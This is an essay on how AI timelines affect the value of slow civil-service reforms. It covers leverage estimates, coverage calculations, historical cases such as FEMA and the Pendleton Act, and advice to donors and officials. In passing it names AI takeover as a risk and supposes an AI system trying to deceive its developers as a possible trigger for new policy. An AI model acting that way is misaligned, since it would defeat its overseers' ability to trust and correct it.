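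Forethought concludes that work to prevent takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2–10 years. Within that range, people who can start work immediately have the most leverage if automation comes early, while funders have the most if it comes late, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. Efforts to improve the future probably have the most leverage if full automation is more than ten years away, mainly because humans would then be more likely to avoid a takeover.

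The note gives two estimates, one from each author, of how good the future would be if humans avoided takeover. Each estimate multiplies the chances of avoiding four problems: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and failures to reflect or cooperate well. The future is 29% more valuable after automation in 2035 than after automation in 2027 on one estimate, and 54% more valuable on the other. If both worlds are equally likely, the higher estimate implies that cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

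These numbers are fragile, since the authors say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have led them to rate the future most highly in the 2027 world. The distinction between the two aims is more useful than the numbers, and it changes how a planner should weight a slow reform.

For reforms meant to help prevent takeover, for example by improving inspection of AI companies, the 2–10 year range runs from about 2028 to 2036. A two-year reform begun in January 2027 would be ready for almost all of that range, a six-year reform for the last few years, and a ten-year reform for none of it. A low multiplier after 2036 is reasonable for this purpose.

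The multiplier after 2036 should arguably be above one if the aim is to make a surviving society fairer or better run, for example by taxing the gains from AI and paying people who have lost their jobs. A merit system that makes it harder for a leader to fill the government with loyalists might also reduce the concentration of power. Both authors thought such concentration was more likely if AI research became automated in 2027 than in 2035.

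Forethought also thinks that if AI progress were slower, institutions would have more warning and more help from controllable AI, and governments would be more likely to control AI development. Government control would reduce the influence of the AI safety community, whose contacts are mostly in AI companies, but a reform that makes officials more capable could then improve more decisions. However, long timelines also make it more likely that China leads in AI, in which case reforming the American or British civil service would affect fewer of the important decisions.

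### Ord's five-year book

Ord uses a simpler calculation in his essay for Forethought. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, because the author has to plan it, win a contract and write it, then wait for the publisher to print it and for readers to act on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI timelines did not matter.

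Ord has faced this choice himself. Before he wrote *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, he worried that AI might come too soon for the book to be worthwhile, but there turned out to be enough time. Afterwards he thought it was too late to write another, and he now believes he gave too much weight to the argument that time was short.

The same calculation gives a less favourable result on a faster forecast. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, the chance that AI arrives before the start of 2032 is about 54%, if the probability for 2029–2032 is spread evenly over the four years. A five-year project begun in January 2027 would therefore keep about 46% of its value. That loss is much larger than on Ord's forecast, but a project with three times the benefit of the next best option would still be the better choice.

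Ord makes a similar point about long projects in general. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5–10 years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. He also accepts that how neglected a project is can matter more than the risk of being late, which is the reasoning behind Levin's multipliers.

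One of Ord's reasons for optimism, that some long projects grow by compounding, applies less well to government. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, since he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded it in 2009. The gains from a reform inside one agency usually level off, as they did in the American post offices. They compound only if other agencies copy the reform, which took decades for the American merit system.

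### Gains that arrive gradually or fade

Few reforms have no effect for ten years and then take full effect all at once. If a reform delivers half of its effect after two years and the rest after ten, its coverage is half of 85% plus half of 40%, or 62.5%. Including leverage lowers this to about 35%, still well over twice the 13% for a reform that delivers everything at the end. It would have some value whether the crucial decisions came in 2030 or 2040, which is roughly what Mowshowitz asks of a good plan, but it would have none if they came in 2027.

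A new entry exam is more gradual still. Suppose that it comes into force in January 2029 and that the gain grows with the share of staff the agency has replaced. If the agency replaces 6% of its staff a year, the gain reaches 12% of its full size by the start of 2031, 31% by 2035 and 63% by 2045. Taking those years as typical of the three later periods,

coverage = (25% × 0.12) + (20% × 0.31) + (40% × 0.63) ≈ 34%

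At a replacement rate of 13%, coverage rises to 53%. The date for the last period is arbitrary, and an earlier one would lower both figures.

A quick gain that fades, as some of those measured in the trials might, doesn't improve later decisions. If a two-year reform worked perfectly from 2029 to 2032 and then stopped, it would cover only 25% of decision importance.

| How the gain arrives | Coverage by decision importance | Coverage after leverage |
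|---|---|---|
| All after two years, and it lasts | 85% | 56% |
| Half after two years, the rest after ten | 62.5% | 35% |
| New exam, 13% of staff replaced a year | 53% | 28% |
| All after ten years, and it lasts | 40% | 13% |
| New exam, 6% of staff replaced a year | 34% | 17% |
| All after two years, but gone after 2032 | 25% | 24% |

Which reform is worth more depends on the weights. Weighted by decision importance, a lasting reform that takes ten years is worth considerably more than a quick one that disappears after 2032, but with Levin's multipliers the quick one is worth nearly twice as much as the lasting one. A quick gain that lasts does best on both sets of weights, so a planner who is unsure about leverage should care a lot about whether a quick gain can be made to last.

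### The chance of success and the cost of disruption

Coverage doesn't measure whether a reform will work. To account for that, suppose that each reform has a 50% chance of success and would improve performance by 10% if it succeeded, about as much as some of the better results in the trials. Suppose also that each reform reduces output by 4% for ten months, which is the disruption the Institute for Government assumes for a new department.

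The disruption falls in 2027, inside a two-year period that holds 15% of decision importance. If that importance is spread evenly over the 24 months, the cost is 10/24 × 15% × 4%, or 0.25%. For the ten-year reform,

expected value = 50% × 10% × 40% − 0.25% = 1.75%

This is worth as much as a guaranteed 1.75% improvement in performance on every important decision, early or late. The same calculation gives 4.0% for the two-year reform.

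Accounting for leverage gives less weight to the slow reform's benefit, which comes late, and more to its disruption, which comes early. With Levin's weights, the ten-year reform's benefit falls to 0.65% and the harm from disruption rises to 0.73%, so the reform does slightly more harm than good. It would need a 56% chance of success to break even, compared with about 6% without leverage. A new exam should disrupt an agency much less than a merger of departments, so this test is harsh for a hiring reform and fairer for a reorganisation.

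The table changes one input at a time. The first row has a 50% chance of success, a full effect of 10%, ten months of disruption and no leverage.

| Input changed | Two-year reform | Ten-year reform |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Chance of success 25% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Chance of success 6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Full effect 20% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| No disruption | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Twenty months of disruption | 3.8% | 1.5% |
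| Levin's leverage multipliers | 2.1% | −0.1% |

The value of the two-year reform depends most on its chance of success. The 6% figure matches the record of performance rewards in the six African countries that Williams studied. Other kinds of reform have done far better, so the choice of what to reform can matter more than speed. With decisions weighted by importance, a ten-year reform with a 50% chance of success delivers 20% of its full effect on average, while a two-year reform with a 6% chance delivers 5%. The slower reform still delivers more after accounting for leverage, at about 6% compared with 3%.

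For the ten-year reform, the weight given to the years after 2036 matters about as much as the chance of success, since a pessimistic value for either eliminates the benefit. The weight is also harder to estimate. A government can learn about the chance of success by studying why earlier reforms failed or by running a pilot, but it cannot find out in 2027 how much influence officials will have in 2040.

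The size of the full effect usually gets too little attention. Doubling it increases the benefit as much as doubling the chance of success, and nobody has a good estimate of it for work such as advising ministers. Disruption matters least in most rows of the table, but it can determine the result when the benefit is small.

A government whose two-year reform fails finds out in 2029 and can try again, an advantage of speed that a calculation based on one attempt leaves out. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, one attempt delivers on average 42.5% of the full effect, weighted by decision importance. Allowing a second attempt raises this to about 61%, not counting any further disruption. The gain would be smaller if the same obstacle were likely to cause both attempts to fail. A government whose ten-year reform failed might not find out until 2037, unless it had set earlier tests for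 the reform.

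## The case for and against starting decade-long reforms now

The argument against starting a ten-year reform in 2027 runs roughly as follows:

1. Many of the important decisions about AI will come within ten years.
2. A reform that takes ten years cannot improve decisions that come sooner.
3. Nobody can tell today which general reforms would improve the later decisions.
4. The same money and people would achieve more in faster work.
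5. A government in the middle of a large reform may handle a crisis worse than one that had left things alone.

All of these objections are at least partly true. But a person could accept them and still favour some slow reforms, because some important decisions may come later and some reforms disrupt very little.

### Reforms that arrive too late

In a comment on Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022), an essay on how to deploy powerful AI safely, Jackson Wagner doubted that existing governments were up to the job. He wanted to try new institutions, such as better voting systems and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. In *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (2022), Wagner had imagined such ideas spreading as countries competed for faster growth. But he admitted that they might take decades to influence national decisions,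 while advanced AI might come soon. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, replied that this mismatch was a big problem and one of two reasons he did not focus on such work.

The objection has become stronger since then. Wagner thought better institutions would help most if AI arrived in the second half of the century, which now looks very late. But ordinary civil-service reform should take less time than Wagner's proposals because nobody has to invent it. Many countries have hired by exam since the nineteenth century, while no country has ever run its government on prediction markets.

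Wagner answered that reform could still help if transformative AI took longer than expected or if reform moved faster. The first possibility is more convincing, because several forecasts leave a substantial chance that transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s or later, while reforms stall much more often than they finish early. Georgia did replace its traffic police in one summer, but only after a revolution and a landslide election.

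Counting only the benefits of the finished reform also understates its value. *Enough about AI timelines*, an essay by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes people who abandon promising projects because the returns might not peak until 2029. They then spend months looking for something faster, which turns out to be worse. The essay recommends adding up a project's effects over its whole life, including the years before it peaks and the cases in which AI arrives later than the median forecast. This strengthens the case for reforms that deliver some benefits before they are finished. A pay system that does nothing until it opens in 2037 gains only from including the cases in which AI arrives later.

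Officials might also stay important for some time after AI arrives. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord compared a new superintelligent AI to a brilliant graduate applying for a first job. The AI might lack the relationships and organisational knowledge that senior work requires. Ord guesses that it could take six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. If advising ministers is near the upper end, a reform that finishes in 2037 could improve decisions even if AI arrives in 2030. But the range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, and many copies of an AI could pool their experience and learn faster than an official.

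### Choosing a reform for an unfamiliar situation

Karnofsky's other reason was that it is very hard to find reforms that would improve every kind of decision, or to predict what a reform would do in the long run as circumstances change. He preferred to work out which specific measures would reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help governments adopt them. For example, someone who concludes that governments should inspect AI data centres could look for what stops governments from hiring good inspectors.

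Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* described a similar difficulty, which it called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. But the essay also suggests a reply to Karnofsky. Money, political influence and other general resources lose less value when acquired early, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. A lasting improvement to an organisation is also worth more if it comes sooner, because people can use it for more years.

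A competent civil service fits this description fairly well, but Ord counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep. Hiring on merit probably qualifies once the main parties accept it, while a bonus scheme that depends on yearly surveys and a supportive minister does not. Ord was also writing when experts in surveys expected human-level AI in 25 to 35 years, which left much more time for general improvements to produce benefits.

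Caleb Watney makes a broader case for general competence in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He recently became head of public policy at Coefficient Giving, where he is building a team to strengthen institutions before powerful AI arrives. He argues that good outcomes in different policy areas tend to go together because they depend on the same things, such as legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and the ability to carry out a plan. For example, a government that responds quickly to new cyber threats is also more likely to speed up trials of drugs designed by AI. If he is right, planners can strengthen these general abilities without knowing which problem is coming.

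This is most plausible for things every agency does, such as hiring and purchasing, because a 101-day hiring process delays AI specialists and nurses alike. The case is weaker for judgement. Watney wants institutions to be wise as well as capable, but nearly all the measured gains from civil-service reform are in capability, such as cheaper purchases and fewer misdirected letters. Good outcomes in different areas may also go together for other reasons, such as a country's wealth or education, and India's success in space has not fixed its everyday services.

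A more capable government could also do more harm under bad leaders. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI for now while building the ability to regulate it later. Because of the risk of misuse, it leaves out wider emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents. It favours abilities that protect people without making the government more threatening, such as testing AI systems, and recommends that elected bodies oversee the agencies closely. Merit hiring fits this approach well. Making dismissal easier is harder to judge, since a leader could use it to remove either incompetent officials or honest ones.

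Political control can also make expertise harder to build. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought the ruling would make it very difficult for the commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, to build an expert staff.

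### Money, people and attention

Slow reform takes both money and people from faster work, but losing the people probably does more damage. In its note on leverage, Forethought predicts that skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI comes soon, and Watney makes a similar prediction. A donor who funds slow reform may therefore take little away from urgent work, while an experienced AI policy expert who spends three years redesigning job grades takes away a good deal.

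Most government specialists in pay and exams would not otherwise be working on AI. Reform competes with AI work mainly for ministers' time, the best managers, and the personnel and security offices that would also have to bring in AI experts. A government could limit the harm to AI work by letting those offices pause the reform during an emergency.

Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify it many times over. This is a good reason not to reject a reform because of its price. But it doesn't help a government choose between reforms, since nearly all of them would meet this standard, and more money wouldn't give ministers more time.

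Some reforms would pay for themselves even if they didn't improve decisions about AI. If giving purchasing officers more authority lowered prices by 9%, as it did in Punjab, an agency with a $1 billion purchasing bill would save $90 million a year whether or not AI transformed the economy. A government should subtract such savings from the cost of reform before asking whether better decisions about AI would justify the remaining cost. Savings expected in the 2040s are less certain, because AI may have changed the work by then. But if transformative AI comes very late, the public would get nearly all of them.

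Ordinary benefits are also a safer public argument for reform than preparation for AI. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns that people who worry about AI risk may lose influence if many years pass without a transformation. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2029, shorter queues at the benefits office would still be popular, but opponents might want to scrap a new exam that a minister had justified as preparation for its arrival in 2028.

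### Disruption at the wrong moment

The US government's response to Hurricane Katrina shows why the timing of a reorganisation matters. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), previously independent, joined the department in March 2003. In July 2005 the department's head announced another reorganisation, which would move FEMA's work on preparing for disasters elsewhere in the department. Katrina struck Louisiana six weeks later and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA was slow to deliver food, buses and other help, and in 2006 Congress gave it back most of its preparedness work.

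It is hard to say how much of the failure came from reorganisation, because FEMA also had inexperienced leaders and many vacancies, and state and city officials made serious mistakes. But an agency that is changing its structure, budget and reporting lines is in a bad position to deal with a disaster.

The danger depends on how long the disruption lasts, which can be much shorter than the time the reform takes to pay off. If an AI-related crisis has a 10% chance of starting in any given year, the chance that it starts while a merger is disrupting an agency for ten months is about 8%. With four such mergers in a decade, the chance would be almost 30%. A new entry exam could take twenty years to replace most of the staff, but the existing staff would keep working as before.

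A government can also avoid reforming every important agency at once. If the unemployment office is replacing its payment system, the emergency agency should probably wait.

### The cost of waiting

One drawback of waiting until it is clearer when transformative AI will arrive is that a ten-year reform begun in 2032 would not finish until 2042. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful but flexible powers all take years.

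Suppose that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2042, and that the government will find out which in 2032. A ten-year reform begun in January 2027 would provide five years of full benefit in the late case and none in the early one. A reform begun in 2032 would provide none in either case. The expected gain from starting now is therefore two and a half years of full benefit, and starting is worthwhile if the reform costs less than that. This calculation leaves out partial benefits, the risk of failure and anything the reform might do after AI arrives.

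Economists have studied a similar problem in business investment. Uncertainty usually gives a firm a reason to delay an investment it can't undo, because the firm may learn something by waiting. But if a factory takes years to build, a firm that waits for proof of high demand may miss the boom. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that uncertainty discourages investment when construction time is short. When construction time is long enough, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point, then discourages it. Longer construction times widen the range in which uncertainty encourages investment.

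*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that, for lags above a certain length, a firm that values future profits as highly as present ones has the same best plan under uncertainty as under certainty. A government planning a reform can't assume that condition holds, because the chance that AI arrives first and makes the reform useless acts like a discount on later benefits. These models weaken the usual case for waiting, but they don't prove that a government should start now.

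A short delay is easier to defend. Some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so by early 2028 a government will know much more about whether they were right. Waiting a year would mean a ten-year reform ends in 2038 instead of 2037. But if no such AI appears in 2027, the same argument could be used to justify waiting through 2028. During the year's delay, the government could find out what is wrong with the civil service, draft rules and test an exam in one agency. These steps cost little, and the reform would require them anyway.

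### When slow reform is a hedge

Supporters of slow reform sometimes call it a hedge against late AI. It guards against putting every effort into preparing for early AI and having little to show if AI comes late. In the Forethought essay, Ord uses "hedging" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean preparing for early AI more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it.

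In finance, a hedge is an investment that pays off when the investor's other investments do badly. For example, an airline that would lose money if fuel prices rose can buy a contract that pays out when they do. Whether slow reform is a hedge therefore depends on what else its supporters are doing.

| What the government does now | If transformative AI arrives in 2028 | If it arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
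| Emergency preparation only | Better prepared | Civil service may be no better than in 2026 |
| Slow reform only | Unprepared, perhaps in the middle of a reform | Better civil service, if the reform worked |
| Both | Better prepared, but with money spent on an unfinished reform | Better civil service, if the reform worked |

Starting a slow reform is a hedge if the government also has emergency plans for early AI, but a bet on long timelines if it has done nothing about early AI. The reform also needs a reasonable chance of working. Performance rewards that succeed in 6% of attempts would be a poor hedge, however late AI came.

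Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. Supporting a slow reform could therefore hedge an AI safety donor's bet on early AI, but add to a ministry's bet that AI will come late. According to Wiblin, Ord wants governments to prepare for early AI and also build institutions that may take many years. He also wants people to specialise, with some preparing for early AI and others for late AI.

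The value of this hedge depends partly on why transformative AI is late. If governments had agreed to slow it down, officials would have to enforce the agreement, and their competence could matter a great deal. If investors had stopped paying for new data centres, there might be fewer urgent decisions about AI, and most of the gains from reform would come in the ordinary work of government.

### Preparing reforms for a crisis

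A middle position avoids many of these problems. A government can choose slow reforms that bring some benefit early, draft others for use after a crisis, and avoid large reorganisations. For example, it could remove unnecessary approvals and introduce a new exam now, so purchasing improves within two years while the staff changes gradually.

A government can also test several ideas at once. Watney thinks there may not be time for a decade of trial and error, and suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission but different approaches. Three two-year trials of hiring tests would take six years if run one after another, but two if three agencies ran them at the same time. Some steps still have to happen in order, since an agency can't judge how well recruits perform until they have worked there for a while.

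Watney expects major changes in AI policy to come in bursts, separated by long quiet periods. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA, a military research agency and a new education programme within a year. A similar burst could follow a large cyberattack or clear evidence that an AI system had tried to deceive its developers. Watney therefore wants people to agree on good ideas and write the legislation in advance. Otherwise, politicians may resort to "panic, symbolic legislation, industry-written rules" or whatever else is available.

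The Pendleton Act shows how useful a prepared bill can be. Dorman Eaton, a lawyer who had studied Britain's exams and chaired an earlier federal civil service commission, drafted most of it for a group of reformers in New York. Senator George Pendleton introduced the bill in January 1881, six months before President Garfield was shot, but Congress did not pass it even after Garfield died. The Republicans lost control of the House in the November 1882 elections, partly because voters were angry about patronage. The loss gave them a new reason to protect their appointees from a future Democratic president. Congress returned in early December, and President Arthur signed the act six weeks later. Eaton became the first head of the commission it created.

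Because a draft was ready, nobody had to spend another year deciding what the law should say once the bill had the votes. The draft did not create those votes, since the bill had already waited almost two years. The new commission could also learn from Eaton's earlier one, which had already run exams. The Department of Homeland Security had a law but no such head start on its cybersecurity hiring system, which took almost seven years to build.

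A useful draft should therefore come with a tested exam, a pay scale and a plan for checking recruits. Suppose a crisis leads a government to adopt a new exam in January 2029. If it still had to write the rules and build the exam, the exam might begin in January 2031 and have its first effect in January 2033. If both were ready, the exam might begin in July 2029 and have its first effect by July 2031. Preparation would save eighteen months, although existing staff would leave no faster.

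Special hiring powers could help sooner because they do not depend on turnover. Winter and Bullock propose a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They would also expand a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and state governments, so that it also covers AI experts from companies. Watney wants a similar reserve with faster security clearances. These proposals resemble Vaintrob's emergency AI teams and would need the same advance approvals.

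Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire more skilled staff than they currently need. This would be expensive in quiet years, and ambitious people might leave if they had too little to do. Governments could give them ordinary work, such as fixing old payment systems, until an emergency came.

A prepared plan can still be a bad one. A national security commission proposed a new homeland security agency in early 2001, months before the September attacks, but its work did not prevent the later trouble at FEMA. A crisis may be the worst time to carry out a plan that involves merging departments. Drafts also go out of date as AI changes jobs, so someone has to revise them. Watney warns that if an idea becomes too closely identified with one party, the other may oppose it and later undo it. A Democrat sponsored the Pendleton Act and a Republican president signed it, which may have helped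 it survive.

### Advice for donors, governments and officials

A philanthropist can specialise in slow reform, which makes donors' combined funding more balanced if others already pay for urgent work on AI. This argument is weaker if most of the available money already goes to projects that will produce benefits in the 2030s. Drafting laws, testing exams and measuring results are good things to fund because they cost little compared with running an agency. A donor whose only aim is to reduce risks from AI should give little weight to ordinary savings, however valuable to taxpayers. The donor should also check whether a grant would draw people away from more urgent work.

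A government can't leave preparation for early transformative AI to others, because it would have to respond to a crisis in 2028 whatever its ministers had expected. Before it gives much of its ministers' time to a slow reform, it should make sure it can bring in experts and buy equipment quickly. After that, it has good reasons to start cheap, low-disruption reforms without waiting for better forecasts. It also runs the services that would improve, so it should count the reforms' ordinary benefits in full.

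An official has only one career and should consider how much time a project has left rather than its total length. Someone six years into a ten-year reform is four years from the result, so leaving for a new three-year project would produce a result only one year sooner. An official with rare AI skills may do more good in urgent work, but an expert in exams may have little to add there. Ord includes working up to a senior government post among the options that can bring large benefits, but slowly. A junior official who expects to reach such a post only in the late 2030s is betting that transformative AI is still far off, and might prefer a job that would be useful by 2028.
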